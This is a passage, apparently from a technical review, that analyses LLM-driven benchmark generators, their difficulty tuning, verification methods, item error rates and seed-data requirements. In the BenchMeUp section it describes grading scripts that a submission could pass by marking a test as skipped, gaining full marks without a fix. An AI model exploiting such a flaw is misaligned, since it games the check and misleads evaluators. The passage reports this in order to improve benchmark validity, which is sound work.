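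Harder items are also more likely to be faulty. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write 16,669 items at five declared levels of difficulty, then removed those that failed a series of checks. The checks removed 4.3% of items at the lowest level and 19.9% at the highest, calculated from the published counts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many test sets look hard because their items are invalid or ambiguous. They cite a correlation of −0.62 between the share of a model's items that were rejected and how well its remaining items separate stronger models from weaker ones. This is weak evidence, because the correlation covers only six item-writing models and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

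### Constrainedness in BenchAgents

BenchAgents does not aim for a set difficulty, but its verification agent gives each item a score called constrainedness, which users can filter by. The two benchmarks define it differently:

- *Calendar scheduling*: the inverse of the ratio of correct slots to slots when at least one participant is free.
- *Long texts*: the number of constraints in the item divided by the total number of constraints.

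In the three-person schedule shown earlier, at least one person is free in 17 of the one-hour slots that start on the hour, and everyone is free in two of them. The constrainedness is therefore 17/2, or 8.5. If the meeting must be in the first available slot, only one answer is correct and the constrainedness doubles to 17.

Butt and colleagues grouped the items by constrainedness and calculated how often GPT-4o met every constraint. In both benchmarks, this rate fell with each increase in constrainedness among groups with more than ten items. Smaller groups did not always follow the trend, which is unsurprising because one response can change their rate by ten points or more.

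Each added constraint gives a model another chance to fail. But models also met individual constraints less often on items with many constraints, so these items seem to be harder for reasons beyond the extra chances to fail.

The calendar measure mostly reflects how rare correct answers are. It can have the same value for finding one common slot in two calendars as in ten, although scores fell as the number of participants or days rose. It also predicts difficulty better for some models than for others. For example, o1-preview's scheduling results varied less with constrainedness than those of the other models. Difficulty depends partly on the model answering, so no property of the item alone can fully capture it.

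### Tuning a benchmark to a target score

In October 2025, Dsouza and colleagues introduced BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop), which measures difficulty directly and adjusts the settings in response. The user supplies a task description, a list of parameters, a target model and the score that this model should get. BeTaL then repeats these steps:

1. A designer model proposes a value for each parameter.
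2. The system checks that the values are within the allowed ranges and corrects them if necessary.
3. A simulator uses the values to build a small set of problems with known answers.
4. The target model attempts the problems.
5. The system adds the values and the resulting score to the designer's next prompt.

BeTaL is designed to minimise the gap |ρ̂ − ρ| between the measured score ρ̂ and the desired score ρ. After ten rounds, it returns the parameter values that gave the smallest gap.

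Dsouza and colleagues tested BeTaL on three kinds of task:

- *Arithmetic sequences*: the task described above, with settings for the length of the sequence, the choice of operations and the range of starting numbers.
- *Spatial reasoning*: working out where two particles on a grid end up after a series of moves and rotations. The grid can be 5 to 100 squares wide, and the board itself can move.
- *Airline customer service*: using software tools to carry out a customer's request, in an extension of an existing benchmark called τ-bench. The settings include the number of passengers, bags and actions.

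The target scores for OpenAI's o4-mini were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Random search, the first of three baselines, drew half its settings at random and made the other half by slightly changing earlier settings that had come within ten points of the target score. In the other two baselines, a designer model proposed ten settings without feedback. One baseline then chose a setting by testing o4-mini on a few problems, and the other used a small statistical model to predict the gap between o4-mini's score and the target.

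The table gives the average gap in percentage points when o4-mini attempted a larger set of new problems. Ranges cover the three designer models.

| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Best of ten, tested | 11.7–21.4 | 29.8–31.1 | 10.0–20.8 |
| Best of ten, predicted | 22.2–33.1 | 31.2–33.8 | 9.7–20.2 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
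| BeTaL with Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| BeTaL with Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

BeTaL had the smallest gap for every designer and task, but the claimed two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines is too generous. Compared with random search, BeTaL reduced the gap by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 with GPT-5, and by between 1.1 and 2.8 across all designers. The results also varied a lot between the three runs. GPT-5's gap of 5.3 points on spatial reasoning has a margin of error of nearly 13 points, so BeTaL's advantage over random search there could be due to chance.

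Part of the remaining gap is sampling error. Even with perfectly tuned difficulty, a test of 50 airline tasks would miss its target by almost five points on average by chance. The figure is about four points for the 75 arithmetic problems and 1.5 for the 500 spatial problems. The search was noisier because BeTaL tried each arithmetic setting on only ten problems, and any score on ten problems is at least five points away from a target of 25% or 75%.

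The feedback is essential. Without it, GPT-5 had to choose settings by reasoning alone and missed the target by 28 points in arithmetic and 45 in spatial reasoning, which was worse than choosing at random.

Some target scores were hard to reach with the available parameters. The airline and spatial tasks were hard to simplify enough for a score of 90%, and the shortcuts in arithmetic made it hard to lower the score to 25%. Dsouza and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.1 propose new parameters for the airline tasks, such as how cooperative the customer is. With these, BeTaL could reach the two lower target scores, but it missed by up to 24 points on the easier settings.

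A setting tuned for one model may not produce the same score for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same as o4-mini on the airline tasks, but their scores were further from the targets on the other two. BeTaL also needs a generator with adjustable settings and answers that code can check, which rules out many of the tasks that BenchAgents was designed for.

### Items that a model passes half the time

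BeTaL leaves the choice of target score to the user. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that the most informative items are those that a model passes about 50% of the time. They base their system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, on the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, with

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

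The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. These units are called logits.

A pass-or-fail result with pass probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. In the Rasch model, p(1 − p) is also the rate at which the pass probability changes with ability, so a small difference in ability has the largest effect on items with p near 0.5. The information a result gives about ability is the square of this rate divided by the variance, which again equals p(1 − p).

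| Probability of passing | Information per attempt | Attempts needed for a standard error of 0.2 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A saturated benchmark is like the bottom row: it takes thousands of attempts to learn what a well-matched test could show in a hundred.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation tests whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, follow formal constraints, and keep to a correct answer when the user objects. Each item combines a basic request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive counterargument.

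To build the item bank, the researchers generated 500 random combinations for each behaviour and gave them to nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They kept an item if at least one model passed it in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts, which left 293, 299, 183 and 416 items for the four behaviours. They then calculated each item's difficulty from the nine models' results.

If the bank has too few suitable items for a model, a search method creates more. It chooses a request and some additions, tests the model on the result and calculates a reward:

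r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

where p̂ is the measured pass rate. The reward is 1 at 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 0 at 100%. The search increasingly favours requests and additions that have earned high rewards, and it uses more additions when items are too easy and fewer when they are too hard.

The researchers ran this search for each of the nine models, then re-estimated the pass rates using the whole group's responses. In 29 of the 36 combinations of model and behaviour, the average estimated pass rate was between 40% and 60%. The worst result was 83%, for a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests. Stronger models also received harder items, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. Individual items were much less predictable. Their estimated and observed pass rates typically differed by 14 to 34 points, compared with about 8 points from sampling error alone.

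### Hard questions and unlucky draws

A developer looking for a model's weaknesses will be more interested in items that the model nearly always fails. As with AutoBencher's topics, some of these items will look hard only by chance. Suppose a generator has 1,000 templates and a model fails each one half the time. After five attempts at each, about 31 templates will show a failure rate of 100%.

QuickScope, which Lundy and colleagues released in April 2026, uses confidence bounds to identify hard templates. For each template, it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the true failure rate, which move closer together as the model being tested attempts more questions. Once the lower limit reaches a threshold, such as 90%, QuickScope certifies the template as hard. It then divides the remaining attempts between other templates that already look hard and those that might turn out to be hard. It also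 keeps adding new templates, half of which are random, and a statistical model can suggest the rest.

Lundy and colleagues let QuickScope use 20,000 attempts by GPT-5.4 nano on each of three benchmarks: DyVal, a set of grid puzzles and a multiple-choice microeconomics test called STEER-ME. They then retested the highest-ranked templates. On DyVal and the grid puzzles, the top ten had a failure rate above 99%, and the retested rates for all of the top 100 were within the original limits. When they spread the same number of attempts evenly over all templates, the templates they found had an average failure rate below 98%. The difference is small because both benchmarks had many templates that the model almost always failed.

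STEER-ME was harder to assess because guessing gets a quarter of its questions right, so even the hardest templates have a failure rate of only about 75%. At that rate, the variance of each result is nearly 20 times higher than at 99%, so QuickScope needs many more attempts to reach the same certainty. This variance is a problem for QuickScope because it estimates a template's failure rate, whereas Dynamic Boundary Evaluation estimates a model's ability.

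The hardest templates can be very similar. In one DyVal run, QuickScope certified 81 templates, all of them arithmetic. Adding a penalty for similarity reduced the total to 46, but these included six linear equations.

QuickScope's certification establishes only that the failures are consistent. A template with a wrong answer key also produces consistent failures, so QuickScope would certify many of the faulty futoshiki puzzles in SynLogic as hard. QuickScope also cannot search for a chosen score, such as 50%, a feature Lundy and colleagues leave for future work.

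### Comparing scores from different tests

If a generator adapts the difficulty of a separate test for each model until every model scores 50%, the scores can't be used to rank the models. Suppose one model scores 50% on items with a difficulty of 0 and another scores 50% on items with a difficulty of 2. On a shared test with a difficulty of 1, the Rasch model predicts scores of 27% and 73%.

The simplest way to make scores comparable is to tune the test once and give it to every model, as Dsouza and colleagues did with o4-mini's tests. However, the test may be too easy or too hard for some of the models.

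The alternative is to put all items on a common scale, which requires some overlap between tests. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the overlap comes from models that answer several sets of items. If these models do worse on one set than on another, the first set must be harder, and the procedure adjusts its scale to match. Such overlap is easier to get with models than with people, who can rarely answer every question.

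The difficulty scale must also stay fixed. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), a study of test scoring, recalculated item difficulties after changing the other people in the sample. One person's estimated ability moved by 69% of the spread in scores, although that person's answers had not changed.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation keeps the difficulty of each item in its bank fixed. For a new model, it repeatedly selects the item that would be most informative given the current estimate of the model's ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the same approach, which skips items that the model would almost certainly pass or fail.

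The fixed scale seems fairly robust to small changes in the group of models that defines it. When Wang and colleagues left out each of the nine models in turn, the order of the items hardly changed, and no model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082 logits. However, a few items shifted by more than ten logits.

Extending the scale beyond the original nine models is harder. The researchers tested five new models on the four behaviours, and seven of the 20 results fell outside the range of the original nine. One of the five, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of about 3.3 at refusing harmful requests, compared with 1.05 for the best of the nine. The search can find items that Falcon passes half the time, but the researchers have to calculate the difficulty of those items from the original models' responses, and even the best original model should pass them less than 10% of the time.

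The reported standard errors do not seem to reflect this problem. For phi-4, another of the new models, the estimate on harmful requests was 2.26 (standard error 0.026) when the researchers combined the new items with the whole bank, but 2.80 (standard error 0.048) when they used only the bank items selected for that model. These errors are far too small to explain the difference.

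## How do generators verify their items, and how many are still wrong?

Faulty items can look just like hard ones, so a generator can't rely on models' scores alone to find them. Four methods are in use, listed here roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the answer while building the item | The answer fits the problem that the code built | Bugs in the code, or text that describes a different problem |
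| Running the finished item | The item behaved as the check requires, at least once | Anything that the check doesn't test |
| Grounding the item in a source document | Only that the writing model had a text to work from | Misreadings, errors in the source and unclear questions |
| Asking an LLM judge | Nothing, strictly speaking | Mistakes that the judge would also have made |

*KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which introduces three Korean speech benchmarks, provides a rare direct comparison of construction methods in its audit of 120 KMMAU items. Items written by people did no better than those written by a language model (89.7% and 90.0% were answerable), while all the items generated by rules from data about the speakers were answerable. The groups seem to have had only about 30 items each, so the rule-based method could still have an error rate of several per cent.

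### Pass rates and accuracy in BenchAgents

In BenchAgents, code checks whether calendar items have a solution, and GPT-4o makes the other pass-or-fail checks. The checks cover completeness (the prompt includes every constraint), consistency (the prompt's values match the item's settings) and feasibility (a response could meet all the constraints).

Butt and colleagues report the pass rate and accuracy of these checks. The pass rate is the share of generated items that a check accepted. Accuracy is the share of its verdicts that matched human verdicts on a sample of 50 unfiltered items per benchmark. Two people rated each sampled item, and it counted as good only if both accepted it.

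| Check | Calendar, pass rate | Calendar, accuracy | Long texts, pass rate | Long texts, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 99% | 96% | 84% | 80% |
| Completeness | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Consistency | 96% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Feasibility | 93% | (checked by code) | 73% | 76% |

An item is removed if it fails any check. The share of long-text items that survive is therefore between 40%, if no item failed more than one check, and 73%, if the same items failed all of them. For the calendar items, the range is 84% to 93%.

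Butt and colleagues take the high pass rates as a sign of good items, but a lenient check would also produce high pass rates. The consistency check on calendar items accepted 96%, so it probably rejected about two of the 50 in the sample. Its verdicts differed from the human verdicts on seven items. If so, at most two of the seven were false rejections and at least five were false passes, about a tenth of the accepted items. The same calculation for the long texts gives at least six false passes.

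These are rough estimates from a small sample, and the human standard was strict because one objection was enough to fail an item. Some of the false passes would have failed another check. Inconsistent calendar items still matter because the grading code uses the stored settings. If the prompt shows a different schedule, a model can lose marks for correctly solving the problem it was given. Code could probably compare the two schedules more reliably than GPT-4o does.

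False passes leave faulty items in the benchmark, which lowers the scores of models that respond correctly. False rejections discard sound items. Random false rejections only waste money, since the generator can write replacements, but if the rejected items are mostly of one kind, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing.

LLM judges seem to reject hard items more often. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-Plus rate problems from MATH, all of which they assumed to be sound. The model gave harder problems lower ratings. Harder problems tend to be longer, so the model wrote longer analyses of them, which probably gave it more chances to make a mistake. When they controlled for the length of the analysis, difficulty no longer had a significant effect. A filter based on such a judge would therefore tend to make a benchmark easier.

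BenchBench may also have discarded many usable items. Its automatic checks removed 10.7% of everything the models wrote, though some of those items only broke format rules or were impossible to grade automatically. When two people examined 146 items of varying quality, at least one of them found a fatal flaw in just five (3.4%). The human verdicts aren't a firm standard, though. Zheng and colleagues report 97.3% agreement between the raters, which means they agreed on only one of the five flagged items, and the overall rate is high mostly because they rarely found flaws.

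One way to reduce false passes is to test the judge on a known wrong answer, as Benchmark Self-Evolving does.

### Grounding is not a separate check

AutoBencher has a tick for automated verification in the BenchAgents table, but its procedure never checks a finished item. No step compares GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the Wikipedia articles it took them from, and the salience filter applies only to topics. For mathematics, code computes the answer, much as it does in DyVal, but DyVal has a dash in the same column. If that dash means no separate check, AutoBencher should have a dash too.

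Grounding still seems to work fairly well. In the human evaluation of *AutoBencher*, about 5% of the stored answers were wrong, with rates of about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. (The main text gives 6.7% for history and 7.2% for science, but an appendix table has them the other way round.) Li and colleagues compare AutoBencher's error rate with a rate of 1% to 5% in human-made datasets. The published figures don't include the questions in other languages, where translation could have added errors.

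The evaluation checked answers to the knowledge questions only against the Wikipedia articles they came from. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo selected a paragraph from the article, and crowd workers judged whether the answer was correct according to that paragraph. They saw the whole article only if the paragraph didn't contain the answer. This procedure can detect a miscopied date, but it is unlikely to detect an error in Wikipedia or a question with several defensible answers. Computer science PhD students checked the mathematics questions.

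### BenchMeUp and the difference between running and being valid

Software tasks allow a more demanding check, because the system can run the whole item. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, use this to build benchmarks for software-engineering tools. A researcher writes a specification in ordinary language, describing the task, the kind of items wanted, where to find them and what counts as a correct result. The system then works in four phases:

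1. A language model turns the specification into search rules and a construction plan, and a second model reviews both. In one case, the rules turned "popular" projects into those with at least 100 stars on GitHub.
2. Search agents look for suitable material, such as a code change that fixes a bug and adds a test for it.
3. Construction agents turn each candidate into a working item. After every stage, the system replays their scripts in a fresh container, which is an isolated environment with nothing left over from earlier work.
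4. The system gives all the items the same set of commands and tests them once more in a fresh container.

One program-repair item comes from a bug that made an identifier too long. The agent split the original change into the repair and the test. The replay showed that the test failed without the repair and passed with it, and that the item rejected an empty submission.

Replay found many faults that the agents had missed. Of the 198 items that BenchMeUp eventually built, 108 had failed at least one replay. Nearly half of the 170 failures occurred because a build relied on something the agent had left in its own container, so the item would have worked only there.

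Bouzenia and Pradel requested 50 items for each of four tasks. They ran existing tools on the items from start to finish to find out whether the items worked in practice. They also used scripts to test every item against seven criteria, including whether it came from a real source, met the specification's requirements and produced the expected result.

| Task | Built | Packaged | Usable by existing tools | Met all criteria | Codex items that met all criteria |
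|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | 50 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 3 of 50 |
| Reproducing reported issues | 50 | 49 | 46 | 39 | 3 of 50 |
| Choosing compiler settings | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 4 of 50 |
| Fixing code warnings | 48 | 47 | 46 | 45 | 0 of 50 |
| Total | 198 | 196 | 189 | 180 | 10 of 200 |

An item can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. The gap between items that run and items that meet all the criteria is widest for issue reproduction, where a tool must write a test that exposes a reported bug. Existing tools could use 46 of these items, but only 39 met all the criteria. Most of the others came from projects with too few merged changes to satisfy the specification, or had a test that didn't fail before the fix and pass after it.

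Replay can't detect a fault in the check itself. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 items by hand and found three invalid ones, all in issue reproduction. In two, the agent had written its own description of the issue instead of using the original. In the third, the test covered a function unrelated to the issue.

Six of the 40 also had a defective grading script. For example, a submission could mark the relevant test as skipped, and the script would accept it because no test had failed. A target model could then get full marks without fixing anything. The tools in the experiment used simpler commands without this fault, so their results were unaffected. But some of the 180 items that met all the criteria may well have a defective grading script.

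Items can also become invalid after they are built. Some of the packaged items stopped working because outside software they depended on had changed. Storing a copy of the whole environment would prevent much of this.

The 180-to-10 comparison with Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, favored BenchMeUp. Codex ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which BenchMeUp also used for construction, but BenchMeUp had Claude Opus 5 for planning and searching. It spent $0.79 per item, compared with $0.07 for Codex. Bouzenia and Pradel had also revised the specifications in response to BenchMeUp's feedback. Even so, replay addresses one of Codex's main weaknesses, since only 30 of its 91 otherwise acceptable items had an environment that could be built.

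### Checking a benchmark by its results

Another approach is to check whether a benchmark's scores make sense as a whole. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's code changes. In the benchmarks studied, an LLM judge compares a model's code with the developers' code. The system normally accepts a benchmark only if models known to be stronger lead weaker ones by at least five percentage points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. Otherwise, it revises the benchmark and tries again.

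These conditions need no human labels for individual tasks, but adjusting a benchmark until the expected models win is somewhat circular. Shahidi and colleagues therefore tested the finished benchmarks on comparisons they had not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, which is the expected order.

They also broke the grading on purpose, in one case by using a judge that read only the model's account of its work, not the code. This judge still ranked the models correctly by average score, and the system rejected it only because its pass rates of 90% to 96% were too high. A sensible ranking is therefore weak evidence that the grading is sound.

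A larger required margin reduces false acceptances but makes false rejections more likely. When the researchers shuffled the results so that no model was really better, the system with a five-point margin accepted the benchmark within five attempts in at most 1.4% of simulations. With a three-point margin, it did so in between 3.3% and 4.9%. But with the five-point margin, the system also rejected the real judge when the judge was tested on only 52 tasks.

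Company engineers reviewed 30 tasks and rated six poor. They also rated 58 of the judge's verdicts, finding 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed a model for omitting details that appeared in the developers' code but not in the task description. Faults like these lower every model's score, so checking the ranking is unlikely to reveal them.

### BenchMaker and its ten criteria

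Despite the similar title, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* is about a different system, BenchMaker. Yuan and colleagues (a different group from the "Yuan et al." in the BenchAgents table) wanted a generator that needs only a description of what to test. They also proposed ten criteria for judging any generator:

| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the item is clear and its answer correct | LLM judge, corrected for the length of its analysis |
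| Alignment: the item tests what the user asked for | The same |
| Variety of words | Entropy of word frequencies |
| Variety of meaning | Average distance between numerical representations of the texts |
| Variety of knowledge | How much the pattern of models' right and wrong answers differs between items |
| Control of difficulty | Correlation between difficulty labels and models' error rates |
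| Upper limit of difficulty | Models' error rate on the hardest items |
| Effectiveness | Correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmark and on a human-made one |
| Robustness | Correlation between scores on benchmarks made from two wordings of the same request |
| Efficiency | Time and money per item |

Giving a generator a number for each property is far more informative than a tick for automated verification. But only the first criterion directly concerns whether answers are correct, and wrong answers can even improve a generator's result for the upper limit of difficulty.

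BenchMaker writes multiple-choice questions and has two main defences against errors. The model checks its work after each step, starting again if it finds a mistake. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the stored one, it compares the reasoning behind the two and picks the better. These are the results on competition mathematics as Yuan and colleagues added parts of the system one after another, with GPT-4o mini writing the items:

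| Version | Faithfulness (MATH = 1) | Error rate on hardest items | Correlation with MATH scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.665 | 63.5% | 0.687 |
| Plus methods for more variety | 0.623 | 62.8% | 0.778 |
| Plus checks after each step | 0.924 | 55.7% | 0.803 |
| Plus comparison of conflicting answers | 1.019 | 51.5% | 0.838 |
| Full system, with methods for harder items | 0.930 | 76.8% | 0.935 |

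The two checks reduced the models' error rate on the hardest items by 11 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong labels had made the models look worse than they were. Faithfulness then fell again as the system wrote harder items, so faulty labels may also account for some of the final 76.8% error rate.

The full system cost about half a cent per item. In the final version, published in 2026, Yuan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, across 21 models. They describe the results as comparable to human-made benchmarks on most of the criteria, whereas in the 2025 version they described them as superior or comparable on all.

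Items can be faulty even when the correlation is high. The researchers checked 80 items from the 2025 version by hand and found three with a wrong answer and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. The LLM judge flagged five items, but only three of them were faulty. Removing all five would have discarded two good items and left three faulty ones among the remaining 75, still an error rate of 4%.

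### Why a 5% error rate matters most near the top

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 50 of them have a wrong stored answer. A model that solves every problem correctly will lose the mark on those 50 and score 95.0%. A weaker model can get a higher score if it makes some of the same mistakes as the generator:

| Model | Correct on the 950 sound items | Matches the wrong answer on the 50 faulty items | Score |
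|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 (100%) | 0 | 95.0% |
| B | 931 (98%) | 20 | 95.1% |
| C | 912 (96%) | 40 | 95.2% |

The scores reverse the models' true ranking. C could well be a model from the same family as the generator, since the two may share misconceptions.

More generally, let e be the share of faulty items, a a model's accuracy on the sound ones and m the share of faulty items on which it matches the wrong answer. Its score is

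s = (1 − e)a + em.

If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items (5%) have wrong reference answers, a model that scores 95% could have answered anywhere from 94.7% to 100% of the other items correctly. A model can score above 95% only by reproducing some of the wrong answers, and to reach 97% it must match at least 20 of the 50.

Adding items reduces the sampling error, which is about 0.7 points for a score of 95% on 1,000 items, but it doesn't reduce the possible distortion from wrong answers if the error rate stays the same. As a rule of thumb, faulty items alone can't explain a lead larger than the error rate. If 5% of items are faulty, a two-point lead could come entirely from them, but a ten-point lead must be at least partly real on that test.

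AutoBencher's 5% error rate mattered less when the system was new, because the best models scored only about 52% to 68% on its history, economics and science topics, which left room for large differences between models. On a nearly saturated benchmark, the same error rate could account for every mark the best models lose.

Yuan and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion. They assume that two models have the same accuracy p on the faulty items, which make up a share K of the benchmark. If the models score ā and b̄, the difference in their true accuracy is (ā − b̄)/(1 − K). The standard error grows by the same factor, so the strength of the evidence for the ranking doesn't change. (Their formula for the probability that the leader is really better, 1 − Φ(z), falls as the lead grows and should be Φ(z), where z is the lead divided by its standard error.)

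The calculation holds for a given observed lead, but faulty items also shrink that lead. At an error rate of 5%, a true lead of two points would appear as 1.9. The assumption of equal accuracy is a bigger problem because it rules out the case in the table above. That assumption is reasonable for random typing errors, but less so for a language model's mistakes, which other models might repeat.

Repairing items automatically can introduce new faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which three language models rewrote badly worded questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. These figures are approximate because the checker is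 far from perfect. The review also reports that removing badly written questions changes the ranking of models more than removing questions at random, although the remaining questions may also differ in content and difficulty.

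## What takes the place of a seed dataset, and what bias does it bring?

Of the seven systems in the BenchAgents table, only DyVal and BenchAgents itself have a favourable mark under "supports no seed dataset". However, some of the other five don't need existing test items, and DyVal and BenchAgents need other kinds of input.

### What each generator starts from

"Yuan et al." has two rows below because it is unclear which system received its marks.

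| System | Existing test items | Other material | Does a language model write the items? | Published mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEval | HumanEval problems | None | Yes | × |
| Benchmark Self-Evolving | Items from an existing benchmark | None | Yes | × |
| Task Me Anything | None | Images and videos with scene graphs, labelled 3D objects, hand-written task generators | No | × |
| "Yuan et al.", if Auto-Bench | None | Images with captions, object locations and relations | Yes | × |
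| "Yuan et al.", if S-Eval | Risky prompts collected by people | A list of 102 risks, text from the web, known attacks | Yes | × |
| AutoBencher | None for writing items | A subject, plus Wikipedia, Python libraries or a translation model | Yes | × |
| DyVal | None for its reasoning tasks | Hand-written rules | No | ✓ |
| BenchAgents | Optional sample prompts | A task description and developers' edits | Yes | ✓* |

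If a seed dataset means a set of test items, the crosses for EvoEval and Benchmark Self-Evolving are correct, but the one for Task Me Anything is not. Auto-Bench shouldn't have a cross either, because Ji and colleagues built it on COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs. They suggest that a pretrained model could produce the same kinds of annotations for other images.

A cross is fair for *S-Eval*, which trained its prompt-writing model on risky prompts that experts had written or collected. The model can write new prompts from the definition of a risk alone, but one of its three methods still rewrites existing prompts.

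A looser definition of seed data that covers any ready-made data would justify the crosses for Task Me Anything and Auto-Bench. That definition would be relevant to a user who has no annotated images, but it would hide an important difference between seed items, whose answers a model may have memorised, and photographs, which have no question attached.

### Is AutoBencher's cross correct?

The algorithm in *AutoBencher* starts with a subject, two language models and an empty list of earlier topics, and it never gives GPT-4 Turbo an existing test item to work from. Butt and colleagues, however, write that AutoBencher must have a seed dataset to start, like the two systems that rewrite existing items.

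The strongest argument for the cross is that the system needs models' scores on earlier benchmarks to calculate the novelty term. The safety version also takes its harm categories from existing safety datasets.

Novelty affects only the final ranking of topics, and it depends on the scores from earlier benchmarks, not their questions. A user with no earlier benchmark could drop the novelty term and still rank topics by difficulty and separability.

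Butt and colleagues use the cross to claim that AutoBencher needs test items to start. It doesn't, so it should have a tick. The cross would be right if it meant only that the full published method uses earlier benchmarks. Counting Wikipedia as a dataset would not fully justify the cross, because the mathematics questions rely on Python libraries instead.

### Building questions from textbook statements

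Some newer generators use more raw material. *Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 62 university textbooks from 11 disciplines. People took screenshots of suitable passages, and a vision-language model turned them into 21,525 separate statements. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote false versions of almost all of them, for example by reversing cause and effect or changing a detail.

A program draws eight to ten statements for each question and offers four to eight answer options. Each option lists two to four of the statements, and the target model must choose the option that lists the correct ones. A new random draw produces a new test.

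The researchers gave three models five different draws:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.32% | 48.84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.34% | 38.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.35% | 26.55% |

The ranking never changed, but this was an easy test of stability because the models were always at least eight points apart. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 scored 62.07% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.75%. Since scores varied by two or three points between draws, another draw could well reverse their order.

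If the pool of about 43,000 labelled statements leaked, a model could learn which ones are true and answer any question built from them. Liang and colleagues argue that the possible combinations are too numerous to memorise, but the model wouldn't need to memorise them. The stable scores are no evidence against such a leak, because all five tests drew on the same pool.

The method is cheap partly because the annotators need no expertise. They check only that each statement is complete and correctly formatted, so they may not notice if one of DeepSeek-R1's "false" statements is true.

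DeepSeek-R1 was correct on 69.28% of single statements but only 48.99% of full questions. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of understanding several statements together. Guessing explains part of the drop, since a random guess is right half the time on a single statement but only about 18% on a full question.

### Turning code repositories into tasks

A code repository often contains everything a test item needs. When developers fix a reported bug, they usually keep the report, the change to the code and any new tests. SWE-Bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, turns these records into tasks. The agent sees the report and the old code and has to write a fix that passes the tests.

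The hard part is getting old software to run. People did this by hand for SWE-Bench, which limited it to 12 repositories. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, automated the work with a system called SetUpAgent. It needs only a list of repositories and works in three phases:

1. A language model reads the project's instructions and configuration files and extracts the commands for installing and testing it. The system excludes Python packages released after the bug report, so that the old code runs with software from its own time.
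2. The system tries the commands in a clean container. If they fail, the model reads the error messages and revises the commands, up to four times.
3. The system accepts the result if the model judges the installation successful and at least 95% of the project's tests pass.

The researchers then run the tests before and after each historical fix. They keep a task only if at least one test fails without the fix and passes with it. Starting from 8,000 popular Python packages, they produced a benchmark called SWEE-Bench:

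| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Packages on the original list | 8,000 |
| Repositories with a suitable licence | 3,800 |
| Repositories with a suitable fix | 2,377 |
| Repositories that SetUpAgent could run | 514 |
| Fixes collected from those repositories | 2,115 |
| Fixes whose old code SetUpAgent could run | 1,513 |
| Finished tasks | 885 |

The tasks come from 366 repositories, far more than in SWE-Bench. But SetUpAgent could run only 22% of the repositories with a suitable fix, so the benchmark favours software that is easy to install. Vergopoulos and colleagues inspected five failures from SWA-Bench, a second benchmark made from software applications. In three, the only documented way to run the project's tests required Docker containers, which SetUpAgent doesn't support.

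SetUpAgent renews its benchmarks by collecting recent fixes. This protects against contamination better than a new draw from *Encyclo-K*, because a fix made after a model's training data ends can't be in that data. Researchers can also compare results on older and newer tasks. On SWA-Bench, a coding agent using GPT-4o solved 12.2% of tasks from before the model's knowledge cutoff and 7.2% of later ones.

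Vergopoulos and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of contamination, but it was the only statistically significant one in six comparisons across three models and two benchmarks. If the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The later tasks may also have been harder.

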